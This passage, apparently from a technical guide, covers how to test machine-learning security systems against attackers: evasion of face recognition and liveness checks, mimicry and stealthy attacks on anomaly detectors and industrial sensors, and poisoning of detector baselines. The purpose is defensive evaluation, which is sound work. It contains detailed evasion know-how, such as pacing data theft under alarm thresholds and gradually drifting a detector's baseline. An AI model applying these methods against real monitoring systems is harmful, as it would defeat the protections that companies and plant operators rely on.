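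One likely reason is that many commercial systems, after recognising a speed limit sign, keep the limit in memory until the car has passed the sign's position or travelled some distance. To hide the sign, an attacker has to fool the model during the whole approach, because a single correct reading is enough to store the limit.

Suppose a sticker hides a sign in 90% of video frames, and the system examines 20 frames as the car approaches. If the frames were independent, the sticker would hide the sign in all 20 only

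0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

of the time. A paper that reported the share of frames would give the attack a success rate of 90%, though it would usually fail to affect the car. Neighbouring frames look much alike, so the true figure would be higher than 12%, and only a test with a moving car can establish it.

Memory makes it easier to fool the system into seeing a false sign. If a printed pattern looks like a speed limit in only 10% of frames, but one frame is enough for the system to store the sign, the attack succeeds during 88% of approaches. Developers can reduce this risk by requiring several frames to agree before the system stores a sign, but that makes it slightly easier for an attacker to hide real signs. Testers therefore have to measure the two attacks separately.

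A station camera may photograph a wanted person dozens of times, and one good match is enough to alert an officer. A disguise that works in nine photographs out of ten may therefore fail on most visits. A luggage scanner takes only one or a few images of each bag, so it has fewer chances to detect a hidden item.

Some early attacks on stop signs were also easier because they targeted classifiers that received images already cropped to the sign. A detector has to find the sign first, at changing sizes and distances, and the altered signs failed to fool two standard detectors. Results for one part of a system can therefore be a poor guide to the whole system, which may also have memory or a second sensor that makes the attack harder.

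Some of the attacks worked every time on certain functions, so commercial systems are not safe in general. The attacks' low average success rate doesn't protect the owner of a vulnerable model, but it does mean that a buyer shouldn't accept or reject a product because of an attack on another vendor's product.

### Face paint in simulation and on real people

The most careful recent comparison between simulation and reality is *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026), in which Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues looked for simple patterns of stripes or chevrons that people could paint on their faces to avoid face recognition. A face-recognition model turns each photograph into a list of numbers and matches two photographs to the same person if their lists are similar enough. The researchers adjusted the colour, width and angle of the stripes to make the lists less similar.

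Borsukiewicz and colleagues tested the patterns on ten models in three stages. They first laid the patterns digitally over photographs. Then they used ChatGPT's image generator to add them more realistically to 92 photographs. Finally, they painted 20 volunteers and took 1,120 photographs, with five head positions and two distances. Each volunteer posed without paint, with a random pattern and with two optimised patterns.

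Averaged over the models, recognition accuracy was 99.5% without paint, 94.9% with the random pattern, and 82.8% and 80.2% with the two optimised patterns. The random pattern serves as the control. Of the 19.3 points lost with the more effective optimised pattern, 4.6 are due to the presence of paint and 14.7 to the design.

The same pattern had reduced accuracy to 26.2% on the generated images. A tester who used only those images would have expected the models to fail about three times in four, but they actually failed about one time in five. Still, the simulation correctly predicted that the optimised patterns would work better than the random one, and which pattern would work best. Simulation is therefore useful for choosing which attacks to try on real people, but testers shouldn't report its success rates as measurements.

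Accuracy also varied widely between models, so a station operator needs the figure for its own model, not just the average. With the best pattern, one version of FaceNet, an older type of recognition model, was right only 48.7% of the time, while several others stayed above 94%.

The photographs were sharp and evenly lit, which made the attacker's task harder. A distant camera searching a large watchlist could be easier to defeat. Several volunteers reported that their phones wouldn't unlock while they were wearing paint. Borsukiewicz and colleagues suggest that phones require an especially close match to keep strangers out. A strict threshold makes it easier to avoid recognition but harder to impersonate someone, so watchlist cameras and phone locks need separate tests.

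### Testing face checks with photographs and masks

An attacker at a border gate or in a banking app usually wants the system to mistake them for someone else. They can hold up a printed photograph, play a video on a screen or wear a mask. Security specialists call these presentation attacks, because the attacker presents something false to the camera. Many systems therefore have one part that checks whether a live person is in front of the camera and another that compares the face with the one on file.

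The international standard for these tests, ISO/IEC 30107-3, defines three error rates that a buyer should ask for:

- The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the first part accepts as genuine.
- The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine attempts that it rejects as attacks.
- The impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) is the share of impostor attacks that get through the whole system, including the comparison of faces.

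Testers calculate the attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) separately for each kind of attack. Suppose a laboratory makes 200 attempts with paper photographs, of which 2 succeed, and 200 with silicone masks, of which 60 succeed. The rates are 1% and 30%. The combined rate, 15.5%, describes neither attack and depends on how many of each the laboratory tried. An attacker who can afford a mask will use one, so the 30% rate matters most.

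The system may still reject many of the masks that pass the first check when it compares faces. If 30% of masks pass the first check and 40% of those also resemble the victim closely enough, the accept rate for the whole system is 0.3 × 0.4 = 12%. The first check's result alone therefore makes this system look worse than it is. In another system, a weak comparison could make a good first check less useful, so the buyer needs both figures.

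An APCER also means little without the BPCER measured at the same setting, because a manufacturer can lower one rate by letting the other rise. A system that rejects everybody has an APCER of 0% but is useless. A fair comparison fixes the share of genuine users that each system may reject, perhaps at 1%, and then measures how many attacks get through.

In September 2023, Mei Ngan and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published an independent test of 82 programs from 45 developers. The programs had to detect presentation attacks in ordinary images or video, without using special cameras or asking the user to move. The test covered nine kinds of attack, from photographs held up to the camera to elaborate masks. Some programs detected two or three kinds well, but none detected all nine. Combining programs with different strengths can improve detection,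 but each added program may also reject more genuine users.

The programs are now more than three years old, and developers have had time to improve them. NIST also did not test depth or infrared sensors, which give an attacker a second measurement to defeat. The uneven results are still a good reason for buyers to ask which attacks a product has been tested against, because a perfect score against paper photographs doesn't mean the product will resist a mask.

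### Testing for injected video

The tax fraudsters in Shanghai, described earlier, carried out an injection attack, which sends prepared video to the software in place of the camera's pictures. The ISO tests for presentation attacks don't cover injection attacks, so a product can pass every test with photographs and masks and still accept a video file. European standards bodies published a separate specification for injection tests, CEN/TS 18099, in 2024.

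An injection test has to establish whether the system notices that the pictures don't come from its camera, and whether it notices that the face is artificial. These are separate defences, and a single attack with an injected deepfake can't tell them apart. A tester who has permission from the system's owner can separate them with four trials:

| What the system receives | Live from the camera | Injected into the software |
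|---|---|---|
| A real face | A volunteer uses the system normally | A genuine recording of the same volunteer |
| An artificial face | A deepfake of the volunteer on a screen in front of the camera | The same deepfake as a video file |

If the system rejects the injected deepfake but accepts the injected recording of a real face, it has detected flaws in the deepfake and missed the injection, so a better deepfake may get through. If it rejects both injected videos but accepts the volunteer at the camera, it probably detects the injection itself. The deepfake on the screen is an ordinary presentation attack, and the live volunteer shows whether the system is rejecting everything.

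The tester should repeat the trials on every type of device and app that customers can use to reach the system, because a defence built into a phone app may be missing from the website. Average results are less informative here than in tests with masks, because a mask has to work again at each attempt, under slightly different light and at a slightly different angle, while an injected file is identical every time. An attacker who finds one route that works can therefore use it for thousands of accounts until somebody closes it.

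## Testing anomaly detectors against attackers who imitate normal activity

An anomaly detector learns only what normal activity looks like, so an attacker who can do the damage through ordinary-looking steps needs no disguise. By contrast, a baggage scanner learns what knives look like, so a smuggler has to make a knife look like something else. Companies run anomaly detectors on their networks, and waterworks and factories run them on their machinery.

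### How a detector scores events

An event may be a network connection, a command or a reading from a pressure gauge. The software turns it into a list of numbers x, computes an anomaly score s(x) and raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold. Most detectors use one of these scores:

- Distance from a centre. If a computer uploads 400 MB on an average day, with a standard deviation of 100 MB, a day with 750 MB scores (750 − 400)/100 = 3.5. For several measurements at once, the usual score is (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ), where μ is the average and Σ describes how the measurements vary together.
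- Likelihood. Developers fit a probability distribution p to normal events and use the score −log p(x), which is higher for rarer events.
- Reconstruction error. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into fewer numbers and then rebuilds the input from them. After training on normal events, it usually rebuilds similar events well and others badly. The score is the squared difference between the input and the rebuilt version.

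Anomaly detectors measure how unusual an event is, which is not the same as how harmful it is. An engineer who restores a server at three in the morning sets off a false alarm because the work is unusual, even though it is harmless. Attackers try to make harmful activity look ordinary, like an employee who copies and sells the customer records she opens every day.

Even attackers who make no effort to blend in often go undetected. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) trained two anomaly detectors on harmless network flows, which are records that summarise a connection by features such as its duration and packet sizes. The detectors were an autoencoder and an isolation forest, which scores a flow by how quickly random splits of the data separate it from the rest. Zaro set each detector's threshold so that about 1% of harmless flows would raise an alarm. The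 isolation forest caught 10.5% of attack flows and the autoencoder caught 4.6%, averaged over six families of attack.

Both detectors looked much better on a common summary measure, the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless flow. The AUROC was 0.88 for the isolation forest and 0.90 for the autoencoder. The attacks were more unusual than most harmless flows, but not than the oddest 1% of them. Networks carry a lot of odd but harmless traffic, so a buyer should ask for the detection rate at a stated false alarm rate.

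### Why most alarms are false

A false alarm rate of 1% sounds low, but harmless events vastly outnumber attacks. Suppose a network monitor handles 1,000,000 events a day, of which 10 are malicious, and detects 99% of the malicious ones. If r is the share of events that are malicious, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

rd / (rd + (1 − r)f).

Here the monitor raises 9.9 real alarms and about 10,000 false ones a day, so an analyst who opens an alarm has roughly a 1-in-1,000 chance of finding an attack. With the isolation forest's detection rate of 10.5%, it would raise about one real alarm a day alongside the 10,000 false ones.

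People who hear "99% detection and 1% false alarms" tend to expect most alarms to be real. Statisticians call this mistake the base-rate fallacy because it ignores how rare attacks are. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% does little to help, since it adds only one real alarm every ten days. To make half the alarms real, the developers would have to cut the false alarm rate to about 1 in 100,000.

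Axelsson (2000) worked through a similar case in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, using a small office with a few dozen computers. He assumed 1,000,000 log records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. With a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be real.

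Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, so he relied on studies of people who run power stations, mills and large ships. These suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. Software can now group related alarms into a single case, which gives analysts fewer items to review. But grouping doesn't much change the ratio of false alarms to real ones unless a real attack sets off more alarms than a harmless anomaly does, and careful attackers try to set off as few as possible.

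Raising a detector's alarm threshold reduces false alarms but lets a hidden attacker do more harm. *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (2021) describes this trade-off for industrial sensors and suggests changing the threshold at random from one period to the next, so that an attacker can't rely on a high one.

### Hiding an attack in ordinary commands

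Attackers can also make their actions less unusual. Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, called this a mimicry attack and showed how to search for one systematically. They targeted pH, a detector that watched system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system, such as to open a file or send data. During training, pH recorded every sequence of six consecutive calls that a program made in normal use. It then reacted when too many of the program's sequences were missing from its records.

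Let A be the set of call sequences that the detector accepts, and M the set of sequences that achieve the attacker's goal. An undetected attack exists exactly when A and M share a sequence. M is large, because an attacker can pad a sequence with calls that do nothing. For example, a request to open a file that doesn't exist will fail, but pH records it like any other request. Wagner and Soto represented both sets as finite-state machines, so a program could search for a shared sequence in less than a second.

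Wagner and Soto trained the anomaly detector pH on two days of downloads from a file server and chose a published attack on that server more or less at random. pH detected the original attack. Their search also showed that padding could not hide it, because three of its system calls never occurred in normal use. Two of those calls served only to give the attacker an interactive session, so Wagner and Soto changed the attack's goal to adding an administrator account to the password file. Within a few hours they found a sequence of more than 130 calls, eight of which carried out the attack. Every run of six consecutive calls in it had appeared in pH's training data, so no alarm threshold could have caught it.

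They assumed that the attacker knew roughly what pH had learned and had already taken over the server program unnoticed, though in practice the break-in itself may look unusual. They checked the sequence with a separate program instead of carrying out the attack. Still, the experiment shows why testers should consider several goals an attacker might have. A tester who had tried only to hide the original attack would have concluded that pH was safe from it.

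The detector also ignored which file a program asked to open, so a request for a harmless library looked the same as a request for the password file. Checking file names would have made the new attack much harder to hide. Anyone testing a detector should write down what it ignores, because an attacker can change those things freely.

### Sommer and Paxson's case against learned detectors

By 2010, researchers had published many learned intrusion detectors, but few organisations used them. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson tried to explain why in *Outside the Closed World*. They argued that machine learning is better at recognising more of what it has seen than at recognising something new, which is what anomaly detection requires. Mistakes also do more harm in intrusion detection than in, say, product recommendation. Detectors flag unusual activity, but analysts have to work out what it means.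 Normal network traffic varies enormously, and good public data for testing was scarce. Sommer and Paxson recommended building detectors for a narrowly defined threat and finding out why those detectors work.

Zaro has since tested the argument about novelty directly. Zaro trained four classifiers on both harmless and malicious flows: two collections of decision trees (a random forest and XGBoost) and two neural networks. Each test left one family of attacks, such as port scans or password guessing, out of the training data and measured how many flows from that family each model caught.

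| Model | Attack families seen in training | Known attacks, altered to evade detection | Attack families not seen in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100.0% | 99.7% | 76.2% |
| XGBoost | 100.0% | 99.7% | 40.2% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 90.9% | 25.8% |
| Transformer | 99.9% | 94.6% | 22.8% |

The middle column gives the lowest detection rate under any attack Zaro tried within a moderate limit on changes. Zaro had planned to use altered attacks as a substitute for new ones and added the unseen families only to check that the substitute worked, which it didn't. A model can resist small changes to known attacks and still miss most attacks of a new kind, so a test report needs both figures.

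The results support Sommer and Paxson on the whole, though the random forest did much better than their argument might suggest. On a second dataset, it caught 83.3% of attacks from unseen families. But detection sometimes depended on chance. The random forest caught more than 80% of unseen port scans in two of five training runs and about a quarter in the other three, so a tester who trained the model once could have reported either result.

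### Altered numbers that match no real traffic

Zaro's attacks changed the numbers in flow records, a common way to test intrusion detectors. Unlike the pixels in a photograph, these numbers depend on each other. A flow of 10 packets and 5,000 bytes that lasts 2 seconds has an average packet size of 500 bytes and a rate of 2,500 bytes per second. If an attack program changes only the rate, to 1,000 bytes per second, the record describes a connection that can't exist.

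Zaro checked eight such arithmetic relations, all of which held in every unaltered test flow. Depending on the attack and its size, 74% to 93% of altered flows broke them. Zaro then repeated the main attacks, recalculating the dependent numbers after every step, and the detection rates hardly changed. The convolutional network's lowest rate rose from 90.9% to 94.3%, the transformer's fell from 94.6% to 93.2%, and the decision trees' stayed the same. The impossible flows therefore didn't distort these results much. Even flows with correct arithmetic may still be impossible to produce, because some of the numbers also depend on how the victim's computer replies.

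Many studies don't establish whether an attacker could send the altered traffic. Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025), in *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS*, reviewed a series of attacks and repeatedly found no clear account of how the altered features remained valid. For example, an attack on KitNET, a detector made of several autoencoders, lowered the reconstruction error by adjusting all the features together without accounting for how they depend on each other. Nassiri et al. (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, treat their own altered flows as evidence of a weakness in the model, not as proof that an attacker could send such traffic.

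*PLAA* (2026) argues that the limits image researchers set on the size of a change matter little for malicious traffic, which must follow network protocols but needn't resemble the original attack. The altered traffic must also still work as an attack, just as the altered Gmail attachments had to remain working files.

A tester can avoid most of these problems by changing real events and having the detector compute its measurements from the changed events. Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi (2026) came close to this in *Out of Sync, Out of Sight*, using recorded traffic from industrial devices. Many monitors divide traffic into short time windows and compute statistics for each one. The researchers used 2-second windows and shifted the times of individual packets just enough to move some into a neighbouring window. They did not change the packets' contents or shift any packet by more than the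 connection's usual variation in timing, and they recomputed the statistics from the shifted packets. The attacker needed no access to the model or its outputs.

With shifts of up to one second, success against three classifiers ranged from about 0% to 96%, depending on the attack type. In one dataset, the method barely affected detection of attacks that flood a service with traffic. In the other, it hid 85% to 96% of the windows from a slow attack that exhausts a server's connections. Some of these successes came from windows that no longer contained any packets, so the monitor had nothing to classify. Ennaji and colleagues also reported success rates that exclude empty windows, and other testers should do the same. Because they edited recordings, someone would still have to show that the attacks work at the new pace on a live network.

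### Small lies to a machine's controller

In industrial control, an attacker can cause physical damage by falsifying sensor readings. A detector for machinery typically predicts each reading and scores the gap between the predicted and reported values. Suppose an attacker controls the signal from a water tank's level sensor and wants the tank to overflow. The detector raises an alarm if the reported change in level differs from the predicted change by more than 2 cm in any minute.

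The attacker can report 2 cm less than the true rise every minute, and the controller keeps pumping. After an hour, the water is 120 cm higher than the operators believe, and no alarm has gone off. (Sensor noise would reduce this figure somewhat.) A detector that keeps a running total limits the attacker much more. It could add up the part of each minute's gap that exceeds 0.5 cm and raise an alarm when the total passes 10 cm. The same false reports would then set off an alarm in the seventh minute, and the most the attacker could hide in an hour without an alarm is 0.5 × 60 + 10 = 40 cm.

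Researchers call the first kind of detector stateless and the second stateful. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* that many published detectors did not limit the damage a hidden attacker could do. They proposed measuring that damage directly. For both kinds of detector, a poster on their work plots the largest deviation an attacker can cause without detection against the average time between false alarms. An operator can use such a graph to see how much larger an undetected deviation could get if the detector were set to raise fewer false alarms.

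An attacker can set off some alarms and still go undetected. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) distinguishes zero-alarm attacks, which stay below the threshold, from hidden attacks, which set off alarms only as often as normal operation does. If a detector checks one reading a minute and has a false alarm rate of 1%, staff see about 14 alarms a day even without an attack. According to *Grounds for Suspicion* (2021), an attacker who knows the detector's settings may choose to cause about that many. Testers should try both types of attack and see whether staff investigate the alarms, because a hidden attack works only if the alarms are not investigated.

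More complex models don't necessarily solve the problem. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026), which proposes a rival method, explains that a large autoencoder may learn to reconstruct small manipulations as accurately as ordinary noise, so the reconstruction error stays low. The paper adds that USAD, a detector that uses adversarial training, can still perform poorly against attacks that stay within two standard deviations of normal data.

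*Baiting AI* (Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues, 2026) describes the most realistic recent experiment, which used a physical system for mixing liquids that included a Siemens industrial controller and commercial network hardware. The attacker was a pair of programs that learned by trial and error, one choosing when to interfere and the other how. Their small, well-timed disturbances gradually wore out equipment and spoiled the mixture. The attacker already had access to the controller, its remote connections or the signals between them.

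The attacks reduced the share of intrusions that five neural-network detectors caught. The reduction was 17% to 28% when the attacker knew nothing about the detectors' inner workings, 29% to 69% with partial knowledge, and up to 99.95% with full knowledge. The attacks ran on real machinery, so the machine states they produced were physically possible. But Pasikhani and colleagues expect the method to work best in processes such as blending and filtering, where normal variation can hide small delays. Fast motion and safety systems leave much less room for such delays. The experiments didn't include detectors that check physical rules, such as whether the amount of water leaving a pipe matches the amount entering it.

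### How faulty benchmarks raise scores

Sommer and Paxson considered the standard public datasets of their day too old for new research. CIC-IDS2017, a popular replacement containing five days of network traffic, is now nine years old. Researchers later found systematic mistakes in how its creators had grouped packets into flows and labelled them. Zaro therefore used a corrected version, but still had to remove 384,774 of about 2.1 million flows, all but 28 of which were exact duplicates.

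Duplicates raise scores because the same flow may appear in both the training and test sets. Near-duplicates have a similar effect, since one attack session can produce many almost identical flows and a random split puts some of them in each set. Zaro described the resulting detection rates of nearly 100% as an upper limit on performance in the field, not an estimate of it.

When Zaro instead trained on the earliest 70% of flows in each family and tested on the rest, the convolutional network's detection rate for known attacks fell from 99.9% to 96.2%. The three models' false alarm rates rose from about 1% to between 1.4% and 1.6%. At 1,000,000 events a day, that would add 4,000 to 6,000 false alarms daily, even though the training and test traffic came from the same recordings.

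Errors in a benchmark can account for nearly all of a model's apparent skill. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, cites a model that looked for security flaws in program code and had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 68% on a widely used benchmark. After researchers removed duplicates and wrong labels, the score dropped to about 3%. The case concerns code, not network traffic, but buyers should ask about duplicates and wrong labels in benchmarks for both.

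Industrial benchmarks often contain too few attacks. SWaT, a small working water treatment plant in Singapore, is the source of one of the most widely used datasets on the security of water systems, according to *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025). *Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems* (2025) reports that earlier tests of detectors at the plant used only 36 hand-designed attacks, some of which had no effect on the water. The paper describes a program that generated more than 100,000 attack patterns from the plant's data. The larger set covers more possibilities, but testers still need to check whether each pattern causes harm.

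### The steps of a mimicry test

A benchmark contains attacks that other people chose, usually before the detector existed. A test against imitation has to start from what an attacker wants and look for a quiet way to get it:

1. List the harmful goals and choose a unit for each, such as gigabytes stolen or centimetres of overflow.
2. Write down what the detector measures, over what period, and what it ignores.
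3. For each goal, collect as many ways of reaching it as possible, and find the one that looks least unusual to the detector.
4. Carry it out on a test network or test machinery, with real packets, commands or movements.
5. Check that it still achieves the goal.
6. Repeat this at several thresholds, and record the greatest harm and the false alarm rate at each.

In step 3, an attack is a sequence of events x₁, x₂, … and the tester looks for the sequence that reaches the goal with the smallest value of

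max over t of s(xₜ).

The tester scores an attack by its most unusual event. If that event's score is below the detector's threshold, the attack raises no alarm. For a stateful detector, the tester uses the running total of event scores instead.

An attacker's least unusual route may take several steps that accomplish nothing by themselves. *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (Choi, Alfeld and Ma, 2026) describes a way to plan such routes, using a self-driving car as an example. Suppose an attacker wants the car to stop and can sometimes make its camera detect an obstacle that isn't there. One false obstacle may be enough if the car usually brakes for obstacles, but if it usually overtakes them, the attacker has to block several lanes first. The method uses the estimated chances of success to compute the best action in each of the car's states.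 Choi and colleagues haven't yet tested it on a real system, but a tester can use the same approach to avoid judging each step in isolation.

The tester should also carry out each attack without any imitation, as a control. If the detector misses the plain version too, the problem is poor detection, and making the detector harder to fool by imitation won't fix it. Failing to find a version that evades the detector is weak evidence that none exists unless the search was exhaustive, as it was for Wagner and Soto's padded sequences. With more complex detectors, testers should report how long they searched and what they tried.

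### What imitation costs the attacker

An anomaly detector can still be useful when attackers evade it by imitating normal activity, because it limits what they can do while staying hidden. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* makes this point about industrial systems. Testers can measure this limit by comparing how much harm an attacker does with and without imitation.

The criminal group wants to send 20 GB of stolen files out of a company's network from a computer that normally uploads an average of 400 MB a day, with a standard deviation of 100 MB. Sending everything at once would take about half an hour on a 100-megabit connection. To stay hidden, the group waits until late each evening and uploads just enough to bring the day's total to 10 MB below the detector's threshold. The table assumes that normal uploads follow a bell curve and that the company has 1,000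 such computers.

| Daily threshold | False alarms per day | Days needed to send 20 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 600 MB | 23 | 105 |
| 700 MB | 1.4 | 69 |
| 800 MB | 0.03 | 51 |

The detector lengthens the theft from half an hour to weeks or months. If traffic follows a bell curve, raising the threshold from 600 MB to 800 MB nearly eliminates false alarms and only halves the time the thieves need. But real traffic has more extreme values than a bell curve would have. If staff occasionally upload large videos and the company therefore needs a 5 GB threshold to keep false alarms down, the thieves can finish in five days.

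A second check on weekly totals would slow attackers down further. If daily uploads vary independently, a normal week averages 2,800 MB with a standard deviation of about 265 MB. A threshold three standard deviations above the average would let attackers steal about 790 MB a week. Combined with the 700 MB daily limit, this check increases the time needed to steal the files from 69 days to about 25 weeks and adds only one or two false alarms a week across the company. The calculation assumes that the detector's record of normal uploads stays fixed. A detector that keeps updating its record may start to classify the higher totals as normal.

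The extra time helps only if something else can expose the thieves. Suppose the company's other security measures have a 2% chance of exposing them each day. The thieves would then finish a half-hour theft almost every time, a 69-day theft about 25% of the time and a 25-week theft about 3% of the time. If they split the files among ten infected computers, the 69-day theft would take about seven days, though ten infected computers are probably easier to find than one.

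Delay offers much less protection when a single action does the damage. Wagner and Soto's attacker had to give up an interactive session but still got an administrator account by adding one line to a file. In such cases, a tester should record what the attacker had to give up and whether the remaining access would be enough to get it back.

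## Testing whether attackers can corrupt what a system learns

In a poisoning attack, someone changes the data a system learns from so that it later makes the mistake they want. Many anomaly detectors keep learning because normal activity changes as staff take on new work and companies install new software. But a detector that treats yesterday's traffic as normal also learns from whatever an attacker sent yesterday. This makes it easier for thieves to send stolen files out of a company a little at a time.

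Attackers rarely need access to the training database to corrupt what a system learns. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* points out that developers collect malware samples from websites and from honeypots (decoy computers that invite attacks), so an attacker can supply samples too. An attacker can also change an online picture that an image dataset links to, or publish a poisoned model for others to download.

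### A baseline that follows the attacker

Suppose a monitor raises an alarm when a computer's daily uploads exceed 1.5 times its baseline. Each night, it updates the baseline b with that day's total x:

new b = 0.9b + 0.1x.

An attacker who tops up each day's uploads to 1.4b never sets off the alarm. Each day, the new baseline is 0.9b + 0.14b = 1.04b, so the baseline grows by 4% a day. It more than triples in 30 days and passes ten times its original value on day 59. The table shows the effect on a computer that normally uploads 400 MB a day.

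| Days | Baseline | Stolen so far | Stolen if the baseline had stayed at 400 MB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 592 MB | 2.7 GB | 1.6 GB |
| 30 | 1,297 MB | 19.4 GB | 4.8 GB |
| 59 | 4,046 MB | 104 GB | 9.4 GB |

Leaving flagged days out of the update doesn't help, because the monitor flags none of the attacker's days. Updating the baseline more slowly helps, because with a weight of 0.01 on each new day, an attacker needs about 19 months to raise it tenfold. But an employee whose legitimate uploads suddenly doubled would then set off alarms for 41 days instead of 4, even if the monitor learned from flagged days.

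A frozen reference is often a better solution. The operator keeps a copy of the baseline from a period they trust and investigates when the current baseline is more than twice the saved one. In the example, the baseline passes that limit on day 18, after the thieves have taken about 7 GB. The operator has to renew the reference when the work really changes. They should check the recent data first, because any attacker traffic in it would become part of the new reference.

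### Extra traffic on a backbone network

In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) tested poisoning on a detector that watches all the links of a large network at once for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a service with traffic to knock it offline. The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few patterns that account for most of the variation in the data, such as traffic rising on many links during the day. It rebuilds each measurement from these patterns and uses the amount it can't rebuild as the anomaly score. A flood along one route usually fits the patterns badly, so it gets a high score.

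The attacker prepares by sending irregular bursts of extra traffic along that route while the detector is learning. PCA picks patterns by how much variation they explain, so the bursts tilt one of the patterns towards the route. The detector can then rebuild much of the later flood, which lowers the flood's score.

The researchers used traffic data from Abilene, a US backbone network with 12 sites. Nelson (2010) gives the full results in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*. Without poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of floods. It missed 28% after a week in which the attacker raised average traffic on the affected links by 10%. This attacker could see traffic only at the point where the extra traffic entered the network. When the attacker knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic, the detector missed 38%, but Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011)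 say in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that no attacker could know that much.

An attacker who adds traffic gradually needs less of it at any one time. When the attacker increased traffic by 5% each week, the detector, which was retrained weekly, missed 50% of floods after three weeks. Causing the same miss rate in a single week took an increase of about 18%. Before each retraining, the detector discarded the measurements it had flagged, but this removed only about 5% of the slowly growing extra traffic.

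Nelson ran the multi-week tests on simulated traffic. The real traffic changed so much from week to week that the detector often performed poorly even without an attack. The exact figures may therefore not apply to a real network, and an operator whose traffic changes that much would also struggle to tell poisoning from ordinary change.

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) reported in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* that using more patterns did not protect the detector. They turned instead to robust statistics, which limit the influence of a few extreme values. For example, the measurements 9, 10, 10, 11 and 60 have a standard deviation of 20, almost entirely because of the 60, but their median absolute deviation (the median distance from the median) is only 1. The new detector, Antidote, uses the median absolute deviation to choose its patterns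 and also sets its alarm threshold more robustly.

Antidote performed about as well as the original detector on clean data and missed roughly half as many floods after poisoning. When the extra traffic grew by 2% a week, the original detector missed more than half of the floods after ten weeks, and Antidote missed fewer than 20%. With faster growth, Antidote's miss rate rose at first and then fell, because it rejected more and more of the extra traffic. But the researchers designed their strongest attack to defeat PCA, and Nelson lists the worst possible attack on Antidote as an open question.

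### How far a small share of the data can move a detector

Many attackers can only add their own data to a stream that comes mostly from other people. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) worked out how much damage this can do to a detector that averages the last n events and raises an alarm at any event farther than r from that average, or centre. The attacker's best strategy is to place each event at the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the attack they want to hide. Each such event moves the centre by r/n.

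If the attacker supplies all the data, the centre moves steadily. With n = 1,000, moving it by three times the radius r takes 3,000 events. If the detector starts with 1,000 events and never discards any, the same shift takes at least 1,000(e³ − 1), or about 19,000 events. But that detector adapts more and more slowly to legitimate changes.

If the attacker supplies only a share ν of the data, normal events keep pulling the centre back. Let D be the distance the centre has moved, measured in radii. On average, an attack event pushes the centre out by 1/n and a normal event pulls it back by D/n. The two effects balance when

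ν = (1 − ν)D, or D = ν/(1 − ν).

The expected shift cannot exceed this limit, however long the attacker continues. The limit is about 0.05 radii if the attacker controls 5% of the data, and about 0.11 radii at 10%. An attacker needs half of all the data to move the centre by one radius.

Kloft and Laskov checked the formula on real web requests and 20 types of attack. The attacks lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the accepted region, so an attacker would need to send between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic to hide them. The formula predicted a minimum of 15.2% for one attack, and in a simulation that attack failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%. This limit protects a busy website well, but an attacker could easily send 15% of the requests to a server that few people use.

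The formula assumes that the detector keeps accepting normal events. As the centre moves, some normal events fall outside the accepted region, which causes false alarms and increases the attacker's share of the data the detector learns from. Kloft and Laskov therefore suggest that the detector stop learning and return to a safe earlier state when false alarms exceed a set rate. In their tests, 0.5% was a reasonable limit for a detector that normally had a 0.1% false alarm rate. With this safeguard, an attacker who supplies 10% of the data can move the centre by at most about 0.12 radii on average.

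The limit doesn't apply to the upload monitor, because the thieves can change every daily total it learns from. It also doesn't apply to the backbone detector, because the attacker adds a little traffic to many measurements instead of inserting a few new ones. Testers should find out whether an attacker can change existing data or only add new data before they rely on the attacker's small share of the data as protection.

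### Rejecting data that lowers accuracy

Poisoning can also make a system so unreliable that people switch it off. A spammer can send emails full of ordinary words, and when users mark those emails as spam, the filter learns to treat the words as signs of spam. In *Secure Learning and Learning for Security*, Rubinstein reports that when such emails made up 1% of the training messages, the filter's false alarm rate rose to 40%.

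Huang and colleagues describe a defence that trains the filter with and without each new message, compares the two versions on messages with known labels, and rejects the message if it causes substantially more errors. The defence rejected every word-stuffed email, but also some ordinary training messages. The share of legitimate mail classified correctly fell from 98% to 95%, though the share of spam caught rose from 80% to 87%.

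Retraining a large image model for every new picture would cost far too much, but a developer could check a whole batch or supplier this way. The check works only if the bad data lowers accuracy on the known examples, which an attacker who plants a hidden trigger tries to avoid.

### Hidden triggers in image models

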